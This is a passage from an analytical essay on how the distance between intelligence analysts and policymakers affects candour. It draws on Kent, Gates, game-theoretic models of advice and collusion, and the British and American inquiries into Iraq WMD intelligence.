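Even a senior analyst who briefs a leader in person may not know enough about the leader's objectives to give advice. Kerbel and Olcott retell a story from Thomas Fingar, who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau when Madeleine Albright was secretary of state. After he briefed her on a Middle Eastern country, she asked what she should do. He said he was an analyst and didn't do policy. When she insisted, he said he didn't know enough about her objectives. She told him she respected his judgment and wanted to hear it, whether or not she followed it, and he suggested a course of action. An official who knew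 Fingar only as a name on a report would have had less reason to ask him.

### Turning to closer sources

A leader who hears nothing useful from the experts will take advice from someone else. Gates thought most presidents often trusted family, old friends and private contacts at least as much as government agencies. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller once asked Gates's office whether Denmark was planning to sell Greenland, a rumour he had heard from a private source and took seriously until the CIA confirmed it was false. The chief executives McDonald and Westphal studied, who consulted friends more when their companies were doing badly, may have been doing something similar.

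Paul Miller (not the Miller of the Balkan case), who worked on Afghanistan for the NSC staff, described many intelligence reports as "irrelevant and wasted". They were highly polished but had to compete with newspaper headlines, personal experience and what an official remembered from an undergraduate politics professor.

Policymakers can also read the raw intelligence themselves. After Kennedy created the White House Situation Room, the intelligence agencies began sending it unprocessed reports electronically, so the president's staff often saw a cable as soon as the analysts did, or sooner. Kent complained that the people who collected secrets were so proud of them that they circulated them before anyone had evaluated them, which encouraged policymakers to become "junior grade intelligence officers". An official who has already read a cable has less reason to wait for an analyst's assessment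 of it.

Gates believes this habit played an important part in the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. In 1985, he writes, no CIA analyst believed Iran was losing its war with Iraq, and only one or two believed its support for terrorism was waning. He says officials with their own agenda ignored or misused the agency's formal assessments. Gates was the CIA's deputy director when he wrote this and had an interest in clearing its analysts, but he also says he had seen officials use raw reports selectively in five administrations.

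Distance does not explain every case of neglect. In 1970 Nixon asked, "What the hell do those clowns do out there in Langley?", referring to the CIA's headquarters in Virginia. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had an equally low opinion of the agency's analysts and complained that they usually sided with whatever view was fashionable in the Washington establishment. When he became secretary of state, he thought no better of the analysts in his own department, although they were much closer to him than the CIA was.

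### Conflict in good faith

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) that intelligence officials and policymakers would come into conflict even if both behaved well. Mohr (2023), in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, summarizes his argument as saying that their different needs and perspectives guarantee conflict. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis held that presidents of every party have difficulty with complexity because they struggle to lead with confidence in an ambiguous world. President George W. Bush's dislike of complexity therefore may not fully explain the neglect of intelligence before the Iraq war.

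A president who wants to send troops abroad has to persuade Congress, allies and voters, and keep his own officials committed to the plan. An analyst who does her job honestly makes this harder, because she will point out what nobody knows, what the plan may cost and how it could fail. He may decide that she is obstructive, and she may decide that he doesn't want the truth.

Gates gives the example of analysts who substantially raised their estimate of North Korea's forces while President Carter was pressing to reduce US forces in South Korea. Analysts revise their figures when they get better information, but Carter had built a policy on the old ones. Gates suggested warning the White House before such revisions appeared, which would have spared Carter the surprise but still left him with a weaker case for withdrawal.

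Leaders may also expect too much of intelligence. Gates thought that presidents knew how hard coups are to predict but still wondered why the billions they spent on intelligence did not prevent surprises. When Congress complained that nobody had foreseen the 1974 coup in Portugal, Kissinger, despite his contempt for analysts, asked why Washington should "know better than the government that's being overthrown".

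If Jervis is right, more contact will clear up misunderstandings about timing, questions and odds, but it won't make bad news welcome.

### Gates's reforms

Gates became the CIA's head of analysis in 1982 and tried to bring its analysts closer to policymakers. He had observed that they knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers", where they would learn the issues, the government's objectives and the people involved. In every assessment, analysts had to state what their main judgments meant for US policy and, ideally, point out an opportunity or a threat facing the officials who would read it.

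Gates also created a staff to review the analysts' work. *The Mysterious Robert Gates* (Parry, 2011), a critical account, reports that he called this staff his "junkyard dog" and that one listener found his speech to the analysts "chilling".

Many analysts resisted because they preferred to work as they had been trained. Others objected on principle. Experienced analysts in a course that Davis taught and Gates had helped commission regularly cited Kent against the reforms. They were drawing on Kent's later views. In 1949 he had wanted analysts to seek all the guidance they could get.

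By 1991 Davis saw a substantial change. Analysts wrote many more memos at the request of particular officials and spoke to them more often. One senior NSC official rated their support in 1989 and 1990 highly, but said he had worked hard at the relationship himself.

That same year, President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to run the CIA, and former colleagues accused him at his Senate hearings of distorting assessments to fit hard-line views. One of them, Carolyn Ekedahl, said Gates and William Casey, the director at the time, had used management tactics to get the conclusions they wanted. Gates rejected the charge and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates' Fiery Rebuttal Shows His Darker Side*, suggested that the analysts had been arrogant and self-absorbed until he shook things up. The Senate confirmed him.

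Both sides may have been partly right. Davis also thought that the analysts had become self-satisfied, and a manager who can reject reports as irrelevant can also reject ones he dislikes. But Ekedahl was complaining about the analysts' own bosses, so her testimony is better evidence against concentrating power in a few managers than against letting analysts talk to policymakers every day.

### What the reviews found

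In the 1990s several groups reviewed US intelligence and mostly agreed with Gates that analysts were still too far from policy. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, called irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicisation. A commission created by Congress reached a similar conclusion in 1996. It found that senior officials with a personal briefer or an intelligence liaison officer were generally satisfied, while many others felt badly served. This is evidence that closeness helps, although officials important enough to have their own briefer probably got better service in other ways too.

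These reviews are less independent of one another than they look. Richard Kerr, a former head of CIA analysis, and Morton Abramowitz, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, served on both the Council's task force and another that made much the same criticisms. Davis, who summarised the reviews for the CIA, had helped with two of them. The congressional commission endorsed Davis's remark that an analyst in no danger of being politicised is probably not doing his job.

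Most of the other evidence is testimony from decision-makers or the people who informed them, and they may be poor judges of what helped them. Gates suspected that senior officials had trouble distinguishing what they learned in intelligence reports from what they learned elsewhere. If so, they may underrate the reports. They may also call analysis useful because it suits them. In 21 years in intelligence, Gates never heard anyone describe a CIA assessment as biased if they agreed with it. So the testimony is good evidence that officials ignored a lot of analysis, but much weaker evidence that working more closely with analysts would have improved their decisions.

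### What distance protects

Analysts who work apart from policymakers have time to learn about subjects nobody is asking about yet. Davis gives the example of the Soviet Union's ethnic groups, which suddenly became important. An analyst can't learn such a subject in the week a minister first needs it, and she may never learn it if she spends her days answering his questions. Policymakers seldom stay in their jobs long enough to learn such subjects themselves. Gates had heard that an assistant secretary lasted 21 months on average, while Mohr, a 19-year veteran of intelligence work, says many analysts have studied their area for a decade or more.

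Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, accepts that separation from policymakers gave American analysts a strong ethic of objectivity but made them increasingly irrelevant. He wants to place analysts inside policy offices because he thinks the ethic is probably strong enough to survive the move. That may be true of analysts who learned it while working apart from policymakers, but it is less clear that people who start their careers in a policy office would learn it.

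Distance also lets an agency serve Congress and officials who disagree with one another, because it belongs to none of them. The CIA sent Congress about 5,000 reports in 1986. When the Ford administration asked for more military aid to Cambodia in the mid-1970s, legislators already had an assessment that the situation was hopeless. Officials resented this and suspected the CIA of sabotaging their policies. But Gates came to regard Congress's access as one of the surest guarantees of the agency's objectivity, because members of both parties would see any report that analysts had slanted to please the president.

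His own earlier proposals show how closeness to one reader can weaken another's trust. In 1980 he wanted the CIA to keep the White House better informed about the papers and testimony it gave Congress. He also thought that, in rare cases, the agency should agree to a president's request not to publish an unclassified analysis. Both steps might have made a president more willing to listen, but members of Congress who knew about them would have had reason to wonder what the agency was leaving out.

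## What do formal models say about the best distance?

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled what advisers tell decision-makers. Their models leave out most of what Kent and Gates wrote about, but they let economists change one kind of closeness while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do in a real office. The four models in this section are about how much people report once they have the job, unlike Egorov and Sonin's model of dictators, which was about whom a ruler hires.

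### An adviser who wants something slightly different

Suppose a minister is deciding what share of a budget to spend on flood defences. The right share depends on the flood risk, which only his adviser knows. She wants the share to be five percentage points higher than he would choose if he knew the risk. He knows this about her, but he can't check what she tells him.

If a decision-maker took his adviser's risk figures at face value, she would add five points to each. He expects that and subtracts five, so she adds ten, and exact figures soon mean nothing. But she can still tell him truthfully whether a risk is low, medium or high. He can believe her because these categories don't allow small exaggerations, and calling a low risk medium would usually make him react more strongly than even she wants.

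Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that an adviser in effect tells the decision-maker only which interval the truth lies in. This holds in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which neither person could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better as the two people's preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof of the main theorem, but the theorem itself was right.

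Suppose the right share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each person's loss is the squared difference between what the minister spends and what that person wants him to spend, and the adviser wants him to spend b more than he wants to. The most informative equilibrium has N intervals, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The variance that remains after her advice, which is the minister's average squared error, is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

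With b = 0.05, as in the flood example, N is 3. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the minister spends the midpoint of the one she names. Because she wants higher spending, he can trust her less about high risks, so the intervals get wider towards the top. With b = 0.2, she can tell him only whether the right share is above or below 0.1.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Intervals (N) | Remaining variance | Uncertainty removed |
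|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | none |

At b = 0.25 the minister learns nothing, although he and the adviser still agree that a higher risk calls for more spending. The adviser is worse off too. Before she learns the risk, she would also prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, because his errors hurt her as much as they hurt him.

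These figures are the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the minister ignores everything she says, so she has no reason to say anything informative. Kent described something similar when he warned about analysts who stop sending a policymaker anything that contradicts his preconceptions.

Crawford and Sobel assume that the adviser already knows the truth, that she can lie without penalty and that the decision-maker knows exactly how her goals differ from his. In the basic version she advises him only once, so she has no reputation to protect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. If the decision-maker can check whatever she shows him, he can treat her silence as a sign that the evidence doesn't suit her, which gives her a reason to disclose more.

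Nearly identical goals don't guarantee candour either. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's ranking of the possible projects but ignores what he would gain by rejecting them all. An adviser who thinks restoring a marsh would prevent more flooding than building a wall may still recommend the wall if she expects the minister to approve it but turn down the marsh. In the model, when the value of rejecting everything is moderate, the adviser slants her recommendation towards the project that looks better to the decision-maker once she has recommended it, even in cases where both of them would be better off with another one.

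### An adviser whose boss rewards agreement

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser cares about the policy and has nothing to fear from the decision-maker. In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the adviser is a worker whose supervisor judges her performance.

The firm wants a subordinate to work hard at finding the truth, but nobody can observe her effort, and her supervisor can check her report only against his own opinion. If the firm pays her more when her report is close to his opinion, she has a reason to investigate, because careful work tends to bring her near the truth, and his opinion tends to be near it too. But she also has a reason to find out what he thinks.

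A much cruder version of Prendergast's model shows roughly how much this can matter. A boss and his adviser each estimate some quantity, such as the size of a foreign army. Neither has any idea of the answer beforehand (a flat prior). Both estimates have an error variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. The adviser also guesses the boss's estimate, with an error variance of v, so a small v means she knows his mind well. The boss rewards her for matching his estimate.

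She then has two clues to his estimate, her own evidence and her guess. Her evidence differs from his estimate with a variance of 2, because both of them make errors, and her guess differs from it with a variance of v. The report most likely to match his estimate gives a weight of v/(v+2) to her evidence and the rest to her guess. If she hardly knows him and v is 4, her evidence gets two-thirds of the weight. If she knows him well and v is 0.25, it gets one-ninth.

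A boss who understands that his subordinate slants her report toward his view can partly correct for it. He subtracts the part of her report that reflects his own view and scales up what is left, but this also scales up her errors in guessing what he thinks. The evidence he recovers has a noise variance of 1 + 4/v, compared with 1 if she had reported honestly. This variance is 2 when v is 4 and 17 when v is 0.25.

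The decision-maker's own estimate has an error variance of 1. Combining it with honest advice would reduce the variance to 0.5. Advice from the adviser who hardly knows him reduces it to 0.67, but advice from the one who knows him well reduces it only to 0.94, so consulting her barely improves his estimate.

She will also seem to agree with him much more if she knows him well and shades her report. The average squared gap between her report and his estimate is then 0.22, compared with 2 if she is honest. If he mistakes her for an honest adviser, he will think his error variance has fallen to 0.5 when it is still 0.94.

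In this setting a boss should hide his opinion for as long as he can. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that such bosses want to display dominance, or that they answer to superiors who think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. He offers no data for either. But if the second is right, a separate chain of command will do less to keep an adviser honest than Kent hoped, because her own managers may want her to agree with them for the same reason.

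Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up performance pay altogether so that workers stay honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. He also expected firms to centralise more decisions because workers want to conform.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that firms face this choice, showing that a well-designed contract can make the worker both work hard and tell the truth. In the simplified version, the boss could ask for her evidence and her guess separately, combine them with the weights she would have used, and pay her according to how close the result came to his estimate. She would gain nothing by lying about either. But he would have to know how well she can read him, and few employment contracts contain anything like this.

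Prendergast's worker cares only about pay and an easy life. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a worker who wants to look talented may defy her instructions if she alone knows how good her information is. The problem also shrinks when the truth comes out in time for the boss to reward accuracy. A boss can more easily pay an analyst for accuracy when she forecasts next month's election than when she estimates a foreign leader's intentions.

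### A chief executive who tells a tough board less

Closeness can also affect how much advisers learn. A company's directors advise the chief executive but also monitor him and can overrule him, and they get much of their information about the company from him.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a chief executive who values control and wants a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders. If he tells the board what he knows about the company's options, its advice improves, but it is also more likely to step in and choose for him. More independent directors are more willing to step in, so beyond a certain degree of independence he stops telling them anything. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board.

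Adams and Ferreira use Crawford and Sobel's formulas for the quality of the board's advice, so the earlier figures apply here too. Suppose the chief executive's preferred project differs from the shareholders' by 0.2. The remaining variance is then V = 0.061 if he confides in the board and gets its advice, and M = 0.083 if he doesn't. Suppose also that he values control at B = 0.8, on the same scale as the losses. He will confide in the board only if its independence, measured from 0 to 1, is at most (M − V)/(V(B − V)), which is about 0.5 in this example.

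A fully independent board that he tells nothing takes over the decision 4% of the time. A friendlier board, at the 0.5 limit, takes it over 5% of the time because it knows enough to see when it should. The shareholders' expected loss is 0.122 with the uninformed independent board and 0.096 with the friendlier one. The loss would fall to 0.091 with a fully independent board that knew everything, but he wouldn't tell a fully independent board anything.

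This advantage depends on how much the directors can find out for themselves. In the example, if they could learn what the CEO knows without his help more than about five times in six, shareholders would do better with the fully independent board, even though he would tell it nothing. Adams and Ferreira warn that making a board more independent will not improve governance unless the board also gets better access to information.

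Shareholders can also assign advising and monitoring to separate boards. Germany and some other European countries have a dual system, in which a management board runs the company and a supervisory board oversees it. Adams and Ferreira model this as one board that only advises the chief executive and another that only monitors him, and they assume that the advisers don't pass on what he tells them. Shareholders can then make the monitoring board fully independent without making him less candid with the advisers.

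The drawback of the dual system is that what the chief executive tells his advisers never reaches his supervisors. In the example, the dual system does better than the friendly single board only if the supervisors can find out what they need on their own more than about half the time. Critics of the German system have complained that its supervisors get little information from managers. Adams and Ferreira reply that restricting this information can be worthwhile, particularly when the chief executive cares a great deal about control.

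Separate boards can also have different goals. Adams and Ferreira find that the advisory board should share the chief executive's goals exactly, so that its advice is undistorted, while the supervisory board should share exactly the goals of shareholders.

The model includes no way to punish a chief executive who stays silent. Adams and Ferreira justify this by saying that directors may not know what information they are missing. An examiner with a legal right to see documents would depend less on the chief executive's goodwill, so the case for being friendly would be weaker. Adams and Ferreira also assume that shareholders choose the directors, though they admit that shareholders may have little control over this in practice. In the basic model, a friendly board is merely reluctant to overrule the chief executive. Nobody outside the company relies on a report from the board, so it loses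 no credibility by being friendly.

### An examiner who can accept favours

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models the three-party case. For example, a factory owner who can't judge the quality of a worker's output hires an engineer to check a sample for faults and report back. Tirole also lists an auditor who examines a firm for a bank and a government that oversees a regulated company for voters.

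If the owner can see every payment among the three of them, he can pay the engineer the same whatever she reports, and she has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward her for overlooking faults, she gains by accepting any offer, because flat pay gives her nothing extra for honesty. In Tirole's most extreme example, the owner never observes quality himself and the engineer can always under-report faults, so her reports are worthless and he would do better not to hire her.

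An examiner who cares only about her own gain therefore stays honest only if telling the truth pays her at least as much as colluding would. Suppose an inspector finds a factory unsafe, and a truthful report would cost its owner $10 million. He would spend up to that much on favours to keep her quiet. Favours are worth less to her than they cost him, so suppose she gains 40 cents from each dollar he spends. The people who rely on her report would then have to pay her at least $4 million more for reporting the danger than for hiding it. If one factory in 20 is unsafe, that averages $200,000 per inspection.

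Raising the owner's penalty to $20 million doubles the favours he is willing to offer, so the inspector's reward has to double too. Paying her for bad news also gives her a reason to invent some, or to threaten an innocent owner with a false report, unless other people can check her evidence. It may be cheaper to make favours harder to deliver, for example by banning her from working for the owner later. If favours were worth only 10 cents on the dollar to her, a reward of $1 million would be enough.

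Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French public enterprises usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about them. Such exchanges of favours are easier to sustain in a long relationship, because each side can repay the other later. Tirole thought this might explain why organisations use consultants and move civil servants from post to post. His argument is a reason to limit how long an examiner works with the people she examines, even though she would understand them better if she stayed.

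Later models suggest that collusion can take more forms than in his starkest example, but can also do less damage. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added the possibility that the examined party pays the examiner not to look, which leaves no false report to discover later. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, showed that an examiner whose findings nobody can verify is still worth having if she and the examined party keep some information from each other when they make their deal.

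Tirole takes the engineer's effort as given and assumes she has no conscience or professional pride. Real examiners may have both, so it is no surprise that some refuse bribes. But the model does imply that how examiners are rewarded should affect what they report, and researchers have since tested this by changing auditors' pay. Tirole also assumes that whoever sets the engineer's pay wants the truth, which may not be so when a company hires its own examiner.

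### Shared goals and dependence

These models suggest that advisers are more candid when they share the decision-maker's goals and less candid when they depend on his approval. In Crawford and Sobel's model, reducing the adviser's bias from 0.2 to 0.05 removes about three-quarters of the decision-maker's remaining error. In the simplified yes-man model, the adviser has no policy goals that could differ from her boss's, but her reports are still nearly useless if he rewards agreement and she knows what he thinks.

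Moving an analyst into a minister's office can change both her bias and her dependence on him. She may come to share his aims, which makes it easier for her to tell him things, but she may also come to need his good opinion, which makes it harder. Steinberg, who wants analysts inside policy units, and Kent, who feared what would happen to them there, can each be right about a different effect. The models don't show which effect will be larger in a particular office, because nobody has measured the bias or the dependence there.

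Formal models support Kent's 1949 compromise of daily contact without a shared chain of command. In the simplified model, an adviser's knowledge of her boss's opinion does no harm by itself. She has no reason to shade her report toward his view if someone else decides her pay and doesn't reward agreement with him. But pay is only one kind of approval, and an adviser on a separate payroll can still be excluded from discussions, as Schlesinger might have been over the Bay of Pigs.

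Removing rewards for agreement can also remove an adviser's reason to work hard. If she cares about the outcome, she has her own reason to find out the truth, so shared goals can partly replace performance pay. In an extreme case in Tirole's model, the owner eventually learns how the work turned out, and the engineer is willing to bear the whole financial risk of the result. Her collusion with the worker then costs the owner nothing, because she bears any loss it causes.

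Whether an examiner is biased depends on the goals of the people who rely on her report. An inspector who shares the factory owner's goals is biased from the public's point of view, even if she takes nothing from him. The owner may tell her more because they share goals, as a chief executive tells a friendly board more, but the public then has less reason to believe what she reports.

Sharing a goal is also different from sharing a belief. In the simplified model, the boss's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, so averaging two honest estimates halves the error variance. If the two have read the same reports and talked to the same people, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.9. Kent's analysts and Kennedy's Soviet experts seem to have been in this position over Cuba, so the president learned very little from their agreement.

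## What do government cases show?

In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, the kind of formal forecast Kent's office used to prepare. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of them. They judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and was developing drones, probably to deliver biological agents.

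The Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons after the invasion. It found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991. In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out how the intelligence agencies had been so wrong. Its members and staff saw all the documents the agencies had used and interviewed hundreds of officials. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, found that about the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

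### How the estimate went wrong

The analysts started from a reasonable guess that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past and had obstructed inspectors for years. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one. In the WMD Commission's view, the guess gradually hardened into a presumption, until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons.

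Their treatment of some aluminium tubes shows how this worked. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts asked whether the tubes could work in centrifuges, which they could, and gave too little thought to whether they suited rockets better. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They were right not to take Iraq's word, since it would have said the same either way. But the matching dimensions were much easier to explain if Iraq was building rockets.

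The Department of Energy, which knew most about nuclear technology, did not believe that the tubes were for centrifuges. It still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other things Iraq was buying. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, thought those purchases were not enough evidence without the tubes. A reader who trusted the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have had no reason left to accept the conclusion. But the estimate presented it as the view of "most agencies", which made the two arguments seem to support each other.

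The biological judgments rested on even weaker evidence. Almost all the agencies' information about mobile plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his stories fitted what they already believed. The officials who put the estimate together did not know how much depended on him, or that another of their sources was a known fabricator. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after October, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the UN Security Council.

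The president also received short daily articles on Iraq's weapons, and the commission thought their steady flow made the evidence look stronger than it was. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and each report from an independent source doubles them. After five such reports, he should put the odds at 32 to 1. If all five come from the same man, the odds should be about 2 to 1, but the reader can't make this correction unless someone tells him where the reports came from.

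The rush to produce the estimate made matters worse. Such estimates normally take several months, but Senator Richard Durbin, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, requested this one on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies argued over the draft in a single long meeting, and the specialist committee that often advises on nuclear questions never met during that time to discuss the tubes. Staff were also preparing a public paper on Iraq's weapons, which the White House had requested in May. In trying to make the two documents match, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments, which made the judgments sound more certain. The officials and analysts who drafted the estimate thought more time probably would not have changed its main conclusions.

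The administration had not asked for the estimate. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that before the agencies finished the estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney had already said that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The estimate therefore cannot have been what first convinced Cheney, though it may have helped to persuade Congress and the public.

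### Did officials press the analysts?

The Senate Intelligence Committee published its own investigation in July 2004. According to passages quoted by CNN (2004), it found that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It blamed "group think" for leading the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive.

The committee's members agreed about the agencies' failures but disagreed about the role of the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that Republicans pointed out that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats saw ample evidence that senior officials had intimidated analysts.

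The WMD Commission agreed with the Republicans on this point. The analysts it questioned all said that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgment, and many could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion from the evidence they had. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed that policymakers had never pushed for a "right" answer. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who held his own confidential interviews in 2003, also found no analyst who had changed a judgment. He thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but he attributed this to the amount of work and the seniority of the people waiting for it.

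When the commission questioned the analysts, they defended their judgments as their own, which is fairly good evidence that few of them had knowingly given in to pressure. Everyone knew by then that they had been wrong, and blaming the White House would have given them an excuse. Still, an analyst who had knowingly changed a finding would have had to confess to misconduct to say so, and one who had changed it unconsciously would have denied it in good faith.

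It is weaker evidence about what analysts would have done if they had reached the opposite conclusion about Iraq's weapons. The agencies already agreed with the administration on weapons, so officials had little reason to press analysts about them. Officials had more reason to press analysts on whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, because the agencies were not telling the administration what it hoped to hear. Davis mentions requests that analysts take another look at those ties.

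Officials repeatedly questioned the weapons analysts about the strength of their evidence. The commission considered this entirely legitimate, even when officials asked because they disliked a conclusion or wanted support for a policy. That judgment is reasonable for each question taken separately. But to rule out one-sided questioning, the commission would have had to compare how hard officials questioned welcome and unwelcome findings. Instead, it relied mainly on asking analysts whether anyone had made them change their minds.

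### A climate of agreement

The commission did find that the approach of war affected the analysis. Some analysts sensed that challenging the accepted view, or even failing to confirm it, would be unwelcome. Analysts in the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence described managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. The Energy Department's representatives said nobody had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But one of them said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding it.

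This is hard to call pressure, because nobody outside the department seems to have asked for anything, but the department probably would not have been as reluctant if no war had been coming. The commission kept to its finding of no politicisation because it accepted that the analysts sincerely believed their conclusions. A critic could agree that they were sincere and still think they would have looked harder for contrary evidence without a war approaching.

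The commission cites the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, a post Paul Pillar held at the time, as describing a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable. He did not think this had dictated their view of Iraq's weapons. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Pillar went further and argued that the administration had politicised intelligence without having to pressure analysts directly. Analysts knew which findings the administration wanted, and its repeated questions also determined where they looked. If officials keep asking for evidence of a threat and never ask for evidence against it, analysts will find more evidence of the threat even if they judge every item fairly.

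Pillar knew the work firsthand, but he shared responsibility for it and had reason to spread the blame. He later said he regretted his part in the public paper on Iraq's weapons because its purpose was to win support for a war.

Rovner reaches a similar conclusion in *Fixing the Facts* from the order of events. The agencies' assessments were more tentative before 2002 and became firmer as the administration publicly committed itself to confronting Iraq, which is when his theory predicts that leaders will want intelligence that supports them. In *Intelligence Failures* (2004), a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, had already noted the same change and concluded that it "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly.

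Jessica Mathews, Carnegie's president and a co-author of that study, was less cautious after the Senate committee had reported. In a statement published by the Carnegie Endowment, she accused the committee of denying the obvious. Senior officials had demanded access to raw intelligence and set up a separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon, and she thought political pressure was the only plausible explanation for such departures from normal practice. These steps show that officials were dissatisfied with what the agencies were giving them, but not that analysts yielded to pressure. Officials might have set up their own cell precisely because the agencies would not yield.

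The tubes may also explain the timing. The agencies learned about them in 2001, and without them the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Other countries' intelligence services also thought that Iraq had banned weapons. So the belief was older and more widespread than any pressure from the Bush administration. Political pressure can better explain why so few people rechecked the belief in 2002, when a mistake was about to have much more serious consequences.

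INR was the only agency that rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analysts sat nearer to policymakers than the CIA's did, so the dissent does not fit the idea that distance from policy produces independence. But their Secretary, Powell, was more doubtful about the war than most of his colleagues, which may have made it easier for INR to dissent. An analyst's distance from policymakers may matter less than what the policymaker she works for wants.

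The former INR head who spoke to the commission saw the same trade-off as Kent. He thought that if agencies try too hard to be part of the president's team, their analysts may stop offering dissenting opinions.

### British intelligence and the case for war

In Britain, intelligence chiefs helped write the government's public case about Iraqi weapons. John Scarlett took charge of drafting the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. He chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the heads of the intelligence agencies and other senior officials agree on assessments.

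In 2004 an inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported that it had found no deliberate distortion. But it thought the dossier had gone to the limit of what the intelligence could support and had left out warnings about how thin that intelligence was. Butler also thought the government had been wrong to publish the dossier on the committee's authority, because this drew the committee into a political argument and strained its neutrality. He wanted future chairmen to be people ministers could not influence, probably people in their last job. Like Kent in 1949, he was content for them to deal with ministers regularly, but he wanted to remove the hope of promotion.

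Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that Blair and the dossier had presented the judgments with unjustified certainty, and that the committee should have made clear to him that the intelligence had not established them beyond doubt. Putting its authority behind the dossier had made it harder for the committee to correct him.

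Chilcot also criticised Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), who in September 2002 personally told Blair about a promising new source on Iraq's weapons. The service had not yet evaluated the information properly and later withdrew the source's reporting. Experts in the Ministry of Defence who could have tested the claims did not see the report. Dearlove had the access to a leader that Kent and Gates wanted for analysts, and here he used it to deliver information before the people best able to judge it had done so.

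### Dismissals in Washington in 2025

The Iraq inquiries looked for pressure that officials had mostly not put in writing. The Trump administration acted more openly in 2025. In March the president invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua, claiming the gang was acting for Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, judged in April that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States, though the FBI partly disagreed.

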